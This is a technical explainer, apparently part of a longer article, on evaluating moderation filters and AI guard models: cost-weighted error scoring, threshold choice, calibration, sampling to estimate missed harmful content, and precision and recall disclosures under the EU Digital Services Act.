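A large platform might tolerate a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, while a small forum might tolerate 5%. The large platform would overestimate Filter P if it relied on the filter's 80% recall at a 1% rate, because recall is only 8% at 0.1%. Reporting recall at several rates, or the logarithmic curve that Carlini and colleagues recommend, largely solves this problem. Doing so can also show whether a finding depends on the threshold. When Karne varied the rate from 0.1% to 10%, the text-reading monitors still caught a smaller share of the requests that the model answered than of those it refused.

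Differences in harmless content are harder to allow for. A threshold that flags 1% of everyday chat may flag far more on a forum for crime writers. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) shows that a paper's conclusion can depend on the choice of harmless examples. One monitor caught 72% and 79% of two groups of harmful prompts that the AI models had answered, which looks like a large improvement on the models' own refusals. Its threshold had been set on ordinary harmless prompts, of which the models refused a median of 1%. When the monitors were limited to the models' own false-alarm rate on harmless prompts closer in style to the harmful ones, they did no better than the refusals. Each service therefore has to set the threshold on its own harmless traffic and check recall again.

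Publishing a minimum standard gives developers an incentive to game it. Suppose the standard is 95% severe recall, and a filter catches 90 of 100 severe items. If the developer reclassifies six of the ten misses as mild, recall becomes 90/94, or 95.7%, with no change to the filter. The developer could also raise recall by filling the test with blatant examples or merging a weak category with a strong one. An outside body could prevent much of this by setting the severity definitions in advance and keeping the test items secret.

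User reports offer a partial check on what a service claims. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that every confirmed report of harmful content still on a platform is a known miss, so such reports put a ceiling on recall:

recall ≤ (correct removals) / (correct removals + confirmed misses)

If a service correctly removed 900 items and users' reports confirmed 100 others that it had left up, its recall was at most 90%, even if its test set suggested a higher figure. This upper limit will be too low if the service leaves out correct removals made by any route, including the filter, account bans and legal orders. A high limit doesn't show that recall is high, because other users can't report a grooming message that only the child and the abuser have seen.

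## How can the cost of each kind of error be put into the score?

Severe recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures how well a filter catches the worst content, but it gives mild content no weight. A service that cares about both has to decide how many missed insults are as bad as one missed threat to life. It can then use that number, or even a rough range, to combine all of a filter's errors into one expected cost.

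### Adding up the harm

Give each false alarm a cost C_FP, and give misses a separate cost at each severity, C_mild and C_severe. Then

expected cost per item = (C_FP × false alarms + C_mild × mild misses + C_severe × severe misses) / all items

Only the ratios between the costs affect which filter scores better, so the simplest unit of cost is one false alarm. On the million items described earlier, Filter A missed 1,000 mild items and 50 severe ones, Filter B missed 2,000 mild items and 5 severe ones, and each raised 9,899 false alarms. The table gives each filter's total cost if a mild miss is as bad as five false alarms.

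| Cost of a severe miss | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17,399 | 20,149 |
| 200 | 24,899 | 20,899 |
| 1,000 | 64,899 | 24,899 |

The false alarms cancel out. B avoids 45 severe misses and adds 1,000 mild ones, so it costs less if

C_severe / C_mild > 1,000 / 45, or about 22

This break-even ratio is more useful than the totals because the service doesn't need exact weights. It only has to decide whether missing a threat to life is worse than missing 22 insults. The ratio is uncertain, though, because the severe sample is small. If the 100 severe items are a random sample, B's lead of 45 has a 95% interval of about 34 to 56, which puts the break-even ratio between 18 and 29.

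### From costs to a threshold

Costs also determine where to set the threshold. Suppose a message has probability p of being harmful. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Flagging is at least as good when

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001) gives the general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the service should flag even a message that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

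The rule also works in reverse, so using a threshold of t means treating a miss as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. If a shortage of reviewers forces a service to flag only messages with at least a 2% chance of being a threat, the service is acting as if a missed threat were only 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines. One public dataset on bank loans assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although both refusals have the same effect on the bank's cash. A service would make the same mistake if it counted reviewers' time only for false alarms, since reviewers also read correctly flagged messages. Suppose a review costs 1 and a miss costs 2. The threshold for flagging a message is 1/3 if only false alarms include the review cost, but 1/2 if every flag does. The mistake barely changes the threshold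 when a miss costs 1,000.

With several severity classes, the service chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. Lecture slides from LMU, a university in Munich, call this the minimum expected cost principle. For example, a false alarm might have a cost of 1, a mild miss 5 and a severe miss 1,000.

| | Chance of mild harm | Chance of severe harm | Cost of letting it through | Cost of flagging it |
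|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 1% | 0.2% | 2.05 | 0.99 |
| Message 2 | 15% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The service should flag the first message, which has a 1.2% chance of being harmful, and let through the second, which has a 15% chance. No threshold on the overall probability of harm can produce both decisions. A service can therefore apply different costs to severe content only if the filter outputs a separate probability for that content.

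The same principle can be used to set thresholds for human review and automatic blocking. Suppose a review costs 1 whatever the message contains, blocking a harmless message without review costs 50, and missing a threat costs 1,000. If reviewers make no mistakes, the service should let a message through when the chance that it is a threat is below 0.1%, block it automatically when the chance is above 98%, and send it to a reviewer otherwise.

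### Comparing filters over a range of costs

A developer often has to compare filters before anyone has settled the costs. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, plot a filter's cost against every possible combination of prevalence and error costs. Their horizontal axis is

x = (prevalence × C_FN) / (prevalence × C_FN + (1 − prevalence) × C_FP)

and the vertical axis is the expected cost divided by the cost of getting every item wrong:

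normalised cost = x × miss rate + (1 − x) × false-positive rate

Each operating point becomes a straight line that starts at its false-positive rate and ends at its miss rate. Filter P from the earlier example catches 80% of harmful messages at a false-positive rate of 1%, so its line rises from 0.01 to 0.20. Filter Q catches 95% at a false-positive rate of 10%, so its line falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The two lines cross at x = 0.375. Flagging nothing and flagging everything also have lines, and the lowest line at each point shows which choice has the lowest cost. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the choices are as follows.

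| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 12 | Flag nothing |
| 12 to 600 | Filter P |
| 600 to 18,000 | Filter Q |
| Above 18,000 | Flag everything |

Developers can easily forget the first and last rows. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of an earlier comparison of training methods and found that two of its four cost ratios were so extreme that one of these trivial choices would have had a lower cost than the trained classifiers.

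*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested moderation models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and compared six general-purpose language models by expected cost. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 9.8% of harmless items but missed 54.1% of harmful ones. Qwen2.5-32B flagged 18.6% of harmless items and missed 8.7% of harmful ones. Hu concludes that OLMo is preferable when at most 5% of content is harmful.

That comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing. At 1% prevalence with equal error costs, OLMo's expected cost is 0.102 per item, while running no filter costs 0.010. With these average rates, either no filter or Qwen2.5-32B has a lower expected cost than OLMo at every prevalence and cost ratio. At 1% prevalence, Qwen becomes worth running once a miss is about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. These figures use each model's default decision, and a developer who could adjust OLMo's threshold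 might get better results.

Standard cost curves assign the same cost to every miss, so they don't help in choosing between Filters A and B. A has the same false-positive rate as B and a lower overall miss rate, so its line is never above B's. To fix this, the horizontal axis can show the severe items' share of the total cost of missing every item. A's line then runs from its miss rate on mild items, 10%, to its miss rate on severe items, 50%, and B's runs from 20% to 5%. The lines cross where that share is 18%, which corresponds to the same break-even ratio of 22.

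### Net benefit

Medical researchers use a related method, decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define net benefit as

net benefit = prevalence × recall − (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate × t / (1 − t)

where t is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act. In their example, a doctor is willing to do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That sets t at 10%, so the doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of such thresholds, alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one.

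Net benefit is measured in correct flags. The table gives the results for Filters P and Q on a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful.

| Threshold | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Filter P | Filter Q | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | 750 | 448 | −4,020 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 790 | 850 | 0 |

At the 0.5% threshold, running P is worth as much as catching 750 harmful messages with no false alarms. Net benefit ranks filters in the same order as expected cost, because expected cost divided by C_FN equals prevalence minus net benefit. Its main advantage is that moderators will find 750 correct flags easier to interpret than a normalised cost of 0.04.

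### Why F-beta is a poor substitute

Developers who want to emphasise recall often replace F1 with F-beta:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × true positives / ((1 + β²) × true positives + β² × misses + false alarms)

A miss appears to count β² times as much as a false alarm. With the common choice of β = 2, a miss therefore counts only 4 times as much, and making it count 1,000 times as much would require a β of about 32.

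Even with a suitable β, F-beta doesn't apply the cost ratio consistently. Flagging one more item raises F-beta on average only if the item's probability of being harmful exceeds F-beta/(1 + β²), but under the cost rule the limit is 1/(1 + β²). The two limits are equal only for a perfect filter. A filter with an F-beta of 0.5 could raise its score by flagging items just over half as likely to be harmful as the cost rule requires.

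F-beta can favor the worse filter even when β² is set to how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 500. On the million messages above, P's errors total 109,990 and Q's total 124,900, so P is better. With β² set to 500, however, Q has the higher F-beta, 0.792 against 0.785. F-beta also pools every severity class, so Filter A beats Filter B whatever β the developer chooses.

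### Cost-based thresholds need calibrated scores

The threshold rule compares costs with a probability, but a filter's score can be trusted as a probability only if the filter is calibrated. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing every predicted risk by ten. The ranking of patients and the ROC AUC don't change, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy.

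Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting predictions into bands of confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each band. This average is the expected calibration error. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models (filters for AI chat) on 12 benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average errors were 14.4% on users' prompts, by WildGuard, and 11.4% on AI responses, by MD-Judge. Most models were overconfident. On prompts designed to evade safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%, so good classification didn't guarantee usable probabilities.

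Some newer guards do better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average error of 8.75% for its own model, LLaDA-Guard, and finds that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard classify well but have less reliable confidence. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports 4.3% for a guard that outputs only a label. For a guard that reasoned before deciding, 99.8% of scores were zero or one, which leaves almost no room to choose a threshold.

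The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant fitted on labelled data. Hu found that this cut the calibration error of six overconfident language models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Temperature scaling leaves the ranking and any decision at a 50% threshold unchanged, but it can change decisions at a low threshold. With a temperature of 5, within the range Hu fitted, a score of 0.01% becomes about 14%. A service with a 0.1% threshold would then flag a message it had previously let through.

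A correction may not carry over to new content. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the benchmark items and tested it on the other half. Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on one dataset and applied it to others, and WildGuard's average error on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%. *UniGuard* (2026) found a similar problem with thresholds. Its developers set a confidence threshold so that the guard would decide at least 80% of development cases on its own. Without the calibration step in training, the guard decided only 34% to 42% of cases on three new benchmarks.

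The prevalence of harm in the test set also has to match its prevalence in real traffic. If it doesn't, Elkan gives a formula for converting the probabilities, provided the harmful and harmless items themselves are similar in both. The formula multiplies the odds of harm by the new prevalence odds and divides by the old ones. For example, if a filter is calibrated on a balanced test set, a score of 50% corresponds to a 0.1% probability of harm in traffic where one message in 1,000 is harmful.

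I would put little weight on expected calibration error when the threshold for flagging a message is as low as 0.1%. Suppose a filter gives a large group of messages a score of 0.05% when 0.5% of them are harmful. The calibration error on that group is only 0.45 percentage points, but the service would let every message through when it should flag them all.

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, measured what happens when developers trust the scores. Their risk measure is the share of harmful items among those a filter lets through:

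risk below threshold t = average score below t + average calibration gap below t

The calibration gap is the true probability of harm minus the score. If it is zero, the risk can't exceed the threshold t, so a developer who will accept a 15% risk can set t to 0.15. Messoudi and Mansar tried this with moderation, safety and document-ranking models on six datasets, using limits from 5% to 50%. The risk on test data exceeded the limit in 42% of the 250 cases where they could measure it, by 73 percentage points in the worst case. The threshold could also be too strict. On one dataset, a model called Jev kept the risk at 3.3%, far below a 15% limit, but only by blocking almost a third of harmless prompts.

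They compared this with Learn Then Test, a method that doesn't need calibrated scores. The developer fixes a list of thresholds in advance and takes a fresh set of labelled items. At each threshold, the developer runs a statistical test to check whether the harmful items below it are few enough to rule out a risk above the limit. Testing stops at the first failure, and the developer uses the highest threshold that passed. Risk exceeded the limit in 7.8% of the cases where this method returned a threshold, but the method returned no threshold in 129 of 282 cases.

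Such a test is much more demanding when harmful messages are rare. Between 44% and 67% of the test items in the moderation and safety datasets were harmful. In traffic where 0.1% of messages are harmful, a filter that flagged nothing would meet every limit in the study. To show with 90% confidence that at most 0.01% of the messages let through are harmful, an evaluator would need at least 23,025 labelled messages, none of them harmful. The guarantee also assumes that future messages resemble the labelled ones, which fails if users learn to evade the filter.

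A service with enough labelled examples from its own traffic doesn't need to rely on probabilities. It can measure the total cost of errors at many thresholds on validation data and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost, as LMU's slides recommend. A service that always reviews its 5,000 highest-scoring messages doesn't need calibrated scores either, because it uses only their order. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) found that Jev's confidence could help select cases for review in several settings even though it wasn't consistently calibrated.

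### Where do the weights come from?

A service can choose a weight by adapting the doctor's question about biopsies and asking its policy team how many messages reviewers should be willing to read to find one credible threat to life. If the answer is 1,000, the threshold is 0.1%.

Review costs can put the answer in dollars. If a reviewer costs $250 a day and checks 250 messages, each review costs $1, so accepting 1,000 false alarms to find one more threat means spending about $1,000. At that price, 1,000 may seem far too low, but the calculation leaves out the harm a false alarm does to the user, which may be much larger than $1 if the service removes the message.

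Severity scales and laws give only limited help in deciding how much weight each error should get. BingoGuard's severity levels, for example, put responses in order but don't establish that level 4 is four times as bad as level 1. A survey that asks people to rank harms has the same limitation. The UK's list of offences can help settle which items belong in a severe category, but it doesn't specify how bad it is to miss one of them compared with removing a harmless post.

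A service can also check its existing thresholds for consistency. If it reviews possible spam once the probability reaches 1%, but possible threats only at 2%, it is treating missed spam as about twice as bad as a missed threat. Few people would defend that once they noticed it, and the service can correct it without anyone agreeing on an exact weight.

### The case against a single weighted score

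*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a medical paper, notes that the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are usually impossible to measure. Calculating expected cost requires only the ratio of the two, but a choice of ratio may be just as hard to justify. The errors also harm different people. A missed threat endangers its target, while a wrongful removal silences the person who posted, and neither has agreed to have their harm weighed against the other's.

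A weighted sum can also hide a large rise in wrongful removals. If a severe miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, a filter that catches ten more severe items will score better even if it wrongly flags 9,000 more posts. Human review of flagged posts can limit the damage, but a filter that removes posts automatically would take down all 9,000.

*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), gives evidence of this damage. It cites leaked Meta documents according to which the company's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77% of the time. This probably means that 77% of the deleted Arabic items were nonviolent, not that the systems deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts. On that reading, precision was 23%, which could be acceptable for a queue that people review but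 is very poor for automatic deletion. The burden also fell on Arabic speakers, which a total over all users wouldn't show.

Some wrongful removals are severe. EFF quotes a 2020 Human Rights Watch report warning that an unknown amount of evidence of serious crimes is disappearing. EFF also describes Facebook's mistaken removal of an entire group that supported Chechen independence. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, describes an Emirati journalist who satirised the leader of Hezbollah by adding a rainbow flag to a picture of him. The platform removed the image, although its rules allowed satire. These cases show that giving every false alarm a cost of 1 is as crude as giving every miss the same cost. They don't show how common such errors are, and the Verfassungsblog article notes that companies rarely disclose their error rates.

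The best answer to the objection that any single weight is arbitrary is to report results for a range of weights. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* does this for thresholds from 5%, where a missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, to 30%, where it counts as 2.3 times as bad. If one filter is better over the whole plausible range, people who disagree about the exact weight can still agree on the filter. B is a better choice than A for anyone who thinks a missed threat to life is at least 30 times as bad as a missed insult.

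The objection that one person's safety shouldn't be traded for another's speech still applies when a range is used. To meet it, a service can set separate limits, such as a severe recall of at least 90% and a false-positive rate of at most 1% in every language it serves. On the overall figures, B would pass and A would fail. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar approach to moderation on social platforms. It sets a minimum precision, which could match that of human moderators, and then maximises recall.

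Setting limits still requires a judgement about how much of each error to accept, and limits can be too rigid. If the minimum recall on severe content were 90%, a filter with 89% would fail even if it raised a tenth as many false alarms as one with 90%. Limits also don't rank the filters that pass. A service could rank those by expected cost, since the limits would already have ruled out any filter that had a low expected cost despite failing badly on severe content or wrongly flagging too many posts in one language.

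## How can missed content be counted once a filter is in use?

Severe recall and expected cost both depend on how many harmful items a filter misses. Raters have labelled every item in a test set, so a developer can count the misses there. Once the filter is running, nobody reviews most of what it lets through, and a missed threat looks the same in the service's records as a harmless message.

### Precision is easy to measure and recall is hard

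To estimate precision, a service takes a random sample of flagged items and asks raters to check them. A few hundred are usually enough. If 450 out of 500 flagged items are harmful, precision is 90%, with a 95% interval of 87% to 92%.

Recall also depends on the misses, which are scattered among everything the filter passed. If p is the share of passed items that are harmful, then

recall = (flagged items × precision) / (flagged items × precision + passed items × p)

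The hard part is estimating p. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, work out how many randomly chosen items raters would have to label. To get within 20% of the true p with 95% confidence, the number is

n = (1.96/0.2)² × (1 − p)/p, or about 96 × (1 − p)/p

| Share of passed items that are harmful | Labels needed to get within 20% | Labels needed to get within 10% |
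|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 865 | 3,458 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,508 | 38,031 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95,941 | 383,762 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 960,000 | about 3.8 million |

The sample has to be large enough to contain nearly 100 misses, however rare they are. A reviewer who checks 250 messages a day would need 384 working days to label the sample if 1 in 1,000 messages is a miss, and 3,840 days if 1 in 10,000 is.

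A smaller sample may contain no misses even if the filter has missed some content. If the true share of misses is p, the chance of finding none in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n. So after n items without a miss, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

With Filters A and B, this would prove little about severe content. Filter A let through about 981,000 of the million items, including 50 severe ones. If the service labelled 10,000 of the passed items, it would find no severe misses 60% of the time. With Filter B, which missed only five, it would find none 95% of the time. The usual result would therefore be the same for both filters. For Filter A, finding none would still be consistent with up to 294 severe misses (3/10,000 × 981,000), so it would show only that A's severe recall was at least 50/(50 + 294),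 or 15%. To show that B's severe recall was at least 90%, the service would have to label about 280,000 passed items and find no severe misses.

Raters who mistakenly mark harmless items as harmful can inflate the estimate of p, just as they can distort severe recall on a test set. A second rater can remove most of these errors with little extra work by checking the few items marked as harmful. Privacy is a harder problem, because almost all the chats in a random sample of private chats are innocent conversations that nobody had a reason to read.

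### How stratified sampling reduces the work

Wei and colleagues tested ways to estimate recall on 1.7 million comments from Civil Comments, a former commenting plugin for news sites. About 5.9% of the comments were toxic. They built a crude filter that removed any comment containing one of the ten words that best predicted toxicity. It removed about 57,000 comments, 58% of them toxic.

This filter was nearly 95% accurate, but one that removed nothing would have been 94% accurate. This filter's recall was only 33%, and 4.1% of the comments it let through were toxic. Wei and colleagues call that 4.1% the false negative rate, but the term more often means the share of harmful items that a filter misses, which was 67% here. A platform that reports an "error rate" without defining it could mean either figure.

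Estimating the 4.1% to within 20% takes about 2,250 random labels and puts recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. Stratified sampling needs fewer labels because it concentrates them where the answer is least certain:

1. Train a second classifier to score content for harm. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on comments outside the simulation.
2. Score everything the filter passed, and divide it by score into bins that each hold the same number of items.
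3. Have raters label a small pilot sample from each bin, and estimate the share of harmful items in it, p_h. Adding one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary harmless item to each pilot sample ensures that no bin looks perfectly uniform by luck.
4. Divide the remaining labels among the bins in proportion to N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where N_h is the number of items in the bin. Bins where nearly everything is harmless, or nearly everything is harmful, need few labels.
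5. Average the bins' shares of harmful items, weighting each bin by its size:

p = Σ (N_h/N) × p_h

The best versions needed about half as many labels as random sampling, while the worst saved no labels. When harmful comments were rarer, using more bins didn't help, because each bin then had too few pilot labels to show how varied it was.

The second classifier can be inaccurate or biased without biasing the estimate, since people still decide which sampled items are harmful. But its quality determines how much it reduces the labelling. Suppose the filter passes a million messages and one in 1,000 of them is harmful. If the highest-scoring 1% contain 90% of the misses, dividing the labels ideally between that 1% and the rest would take about 16,000 labels, compared with 96,000 for a random sample of the same precision. If they contain only half the misses, it would take about 57,000. Coded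 grooming messages would probably fall into the second case, because a classifier trained on similar data is likely to miss the same messages as the filter.

### Audits of Reddit and Bluesky

Wei and colleagues also applied the method to personal attacks in six Reddit communities, using data from December 2022. They labelled 400 visible comments from each community, 50 in each of eight bins, and compared the results with the share of comments that had disappeared.

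| Community | Visible comments that were personal attacks | Comments removed | Recall at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 9.9% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 12.9% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15.0% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18.2% |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 40.7% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 83.6% |

The last column is an upper limit because the researchers couldn't read the removed comments, so they counted every removal as a correctly caught personal attack. This inflates the figure for r/legaladvice in particular, where moderators remove many comments for being off topic. The low figures are more informative, because even if every removed comment was a personal attack, r/politics removed only about one attack in ten. Both human moderators and software removed comments, so the figures don't show how well any filter performs on its own.

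The published confidence intervals look too narrow. For r/legaladvice, the interval for the upper limit is 81% to 86%, but the estimate of 1.5% comes from six personal attacks in 400 comments. An ordinary 95% interval for six in 400 runs from 0.7% to 3.2%, which would put the limit between 70% and 92%. Stratification can narrow that range, but the researchers estimate that it reduced the labels needed for r/legaladvice by only a third.

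On Bluesky, the labels that moderators and software apply are public, so outsiders can measure precision as well as recall. Singh and colleagues drew 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, about 111 from each of nine categories. Two of the researchers judged each post, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 837 of the posts to be harmful, which gives a precision of 0.837.

This figure gives every category equal weight, although about 70% of the labels were for pornography. All 111 sampled pornography labels were correct, compared with 89% of the threat labels and 51% of the labels for rudeness. Weighting each category by how often Bluesky applied its label raises precision to about 95%. Some apparent mistakes may also be correct decisions, because the researchers judged replies without seeing the conversation. They agreed with Bluesky on 91% of original posts but only 72%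 of replies.

The recall figure comes from the random sample of 1,000 posts described earlier. Bluesky had labelled six of the 27 harmful posts in it, a recall of 0.222. With so few harmful posts, the 95% interval is wide, from 11% to 41%. Bluesky caught six of the ten posts with the kinds of harm that software labels, with an interval of 31% to 83%. It caught none of the 17 with the kinds that moderators label, with an upper limit of about 18%.

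The audit is therefore good evidence that Bluesky misses most harmful posts, but it provides almost no information about severe content. Credible threats to life are so rare that a random sample of 1,000 posts would probably contain none. By the rule of three, finding none would still be compatible with a rate of three per 1,000.

The researchers found missed posts faster by searching for posts similar to known harmful ones. They took 336 single-image posts that Bluesky's software had labelled and, for each, used an AI model to find the most similar unlabelled post among 40 million. They ran these similar posts through a published version of Bluesky's rules, which flagged 47. Among the other 289, they found 36 harmful posts (12%), compared with about 2% of the unlabelled posts in the random sample.

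The search also showed why the software missed these 36 cases. In 22 of them, the image scored just below a threshold that would have triggered a label. In the other 14, the classifier gave a high score to some visual feature, but no rule used that feature. Bluesky could act on both findings. But the 36 misses can't be used to estimate recall, because lookalikes of harmful posts aren't a representative sample of everything the filter passed.

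### Prevalence reports, user reports and legal search methods

Some platforms already sample their own content and publish the prevalence of posts that break their rules. Wei and colleagues knew of only Facebook, YouTube and Snap doing this when they wrote. Prevalence and a count of correct removals together give recall. If a platform removes 3,000 harmful posts and estimates from a random sample that another 1,000 are still up, its estimated recall is 75%.

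Prevalence alone can't show whether a filter has improved, because it also falls when users post harmful material less often. Facebook draws its sample from views of content, so a post with 10,000 views is 10,000 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a single view. This measures the public's exposure to harm reasonably well, but it gives almost no weight to a grooming message that only one child reads. Prevalence can also fall because the platform removes popular posts faster.

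User reports cost a platform much less than sampling, but they depend on who sees the content and who chooses to report it. People also report posts that break no rule, sometimes maliciously. Confirmed reports give an upper bound on recall, as described earlier, but their number can rise because users have become more alert or the reporting button is easier to find.

Appeals against removals have a similar bias, but they concern false alarms, not misses. Davy gives an example from Meta in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. Total appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that wrongful removals increased. Davy points out that this still doesn't give the system's precision, because many people never appeal and some groups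 appeal more than others. Unlike researchers who study unreported crime, a platform can sample its own decisions and check them.

Lawyers face a similar search problem when they have to hand over nearly every document relevant to a lawsuit. *TAR on Social Media* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) adapts the method lawyers use, technology-assisted review, to content moderation. Reviewers start with at least one known example of the target content. A model trained on it selects the next batch of posts for them to label, then is retrained on their labels. The model can select either the highest-scoring posts or those with the least certain classifications. This repeats until the reviewers have found enough, or until the model is good enough to rank the remaining posts.

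Yang and colleagues tested this on comments from Wikipedia and exchanges from ASKfm, a question-and-answer site, aiming to find 80% of the posts in each category. The method cut review costs by 20% to 55%. In one rare category of cyberbullying, reviewers would have found 80% of the cases after labelling only about 5,000 exchanges.

The experimenters could tell when recall reached 80% because every post already had a label. In practice, as Yang and colleagues note, reviewers would have to estimate recall from a labelled random sample, which brings back the original problem. Also, a model that learns from explicit threats will keep finding explicit threats. If reviewers use this method on content that a filter has passed, the misses they find give another upper limit on recall, not its true value.

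### What the EU requires platforms to disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break these indicators down by official EU language. Wei and colleagues argued that "accuracy" should mean precision and recall, because literal accuracy is high whenever harmful content is rare. They interpret precision as reflecting the protection of free expression and recall as reflecting protection from discriminatory content.

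The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) adopted much the same approach. In its template, platforms report the accuracy, precision and recall of each moderation system and must explain how they calculated them. They must also give a measure of users' exposure to illegal or forbidden content, such as its share of all views. The template lists the miss rate and the share of harmful items among passed content only as examples of further indicators that a platform may describe.

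The template has two gaps that matter for severe content. First, it calls for recall "for automatically removed content", but recall can't be calculated from removed content alone, and the template doesn't specify where platforms should look for misses. Wei and colleagues had warned earlier that a platform could use either all visible content or only content that users had reported, and that the two could give very different results. Second, platforms count removals separately for child sexual abuse material, grooming and terrorist content, but they report recall by system. A platform can therefore give a single recall figure for a classifier that covers both insults and threats.

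The largest platforms must report twice a year and others once. The first reports in the common format were due at the end of February 2026, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says the format makes it easier to compare platforms. That is true, at least in principle, of the number of removals in each category. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the accuracy figures from eight platforms, and the first three columns of the table show these figures.

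| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of harmful items in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
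| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

By these figures, Facebook's systems miss almost half of the harmful content, yet their accuracy rounds to 100%.

The last column follows from the other three. If a platform calculated all three figures on the same items, then

share of items that are harmful = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision]

The results are approximate because some platforms rounded their figures. Even so, three-quarters of what people post on X and 96% of what they post on TikTok can't plausibly be harmful. One likely explanation is that these platforms tested their systems mostly on content that software or users had already flagged. That would leave out harmful posts nobody had noticed and make recall look too high. The platforms may instead have averaged figures from several systems, or added harmful examples to a test set, which wouldn't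 inflate recall if the examples were typical. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same items, because a system with 94% precision and 95% recall is at least 90% accurate.

By contrast, the figures from Facebook, Instagram and YouTube's user content fit data in which harm is rare, as it is in real traffic. These three have the lowest recall. We can't conclude from these figures that X's systems catch nearly twice as much harmful content as Facebook's. YouTube's recall of 0.15% is hard to interpret. Taken literally, it means that the software misses more than 99.8% of the harmful content, but YouTube may have defined recall in an unusual way.

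Trujillo and colleagues also found that only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Readers therefore can't tell whether most systems miss more in smaller languages. The study also found that platforms gave conflicting counts of their own removals. YouTube reported 29.95 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, excluding ads, but the EU's public database of moderation decisions contains 0.17 million. Correct removals are the numerator of recall, so even that part of the calculation is uncertain.

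Davy considers the accuracy information platforms had published under the Act essentially meaningless. The new reports improve on this because platforms must now give precision and recall, which outside experts had asked Facebook to publish in 2019. The reports would be much more useful if each platform also stated how many passed items its raters had checked, how it had chosen them and how many were harmful. Anyone could then calculate recall and its margin of error.

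### Ofcom's position on proactive detection

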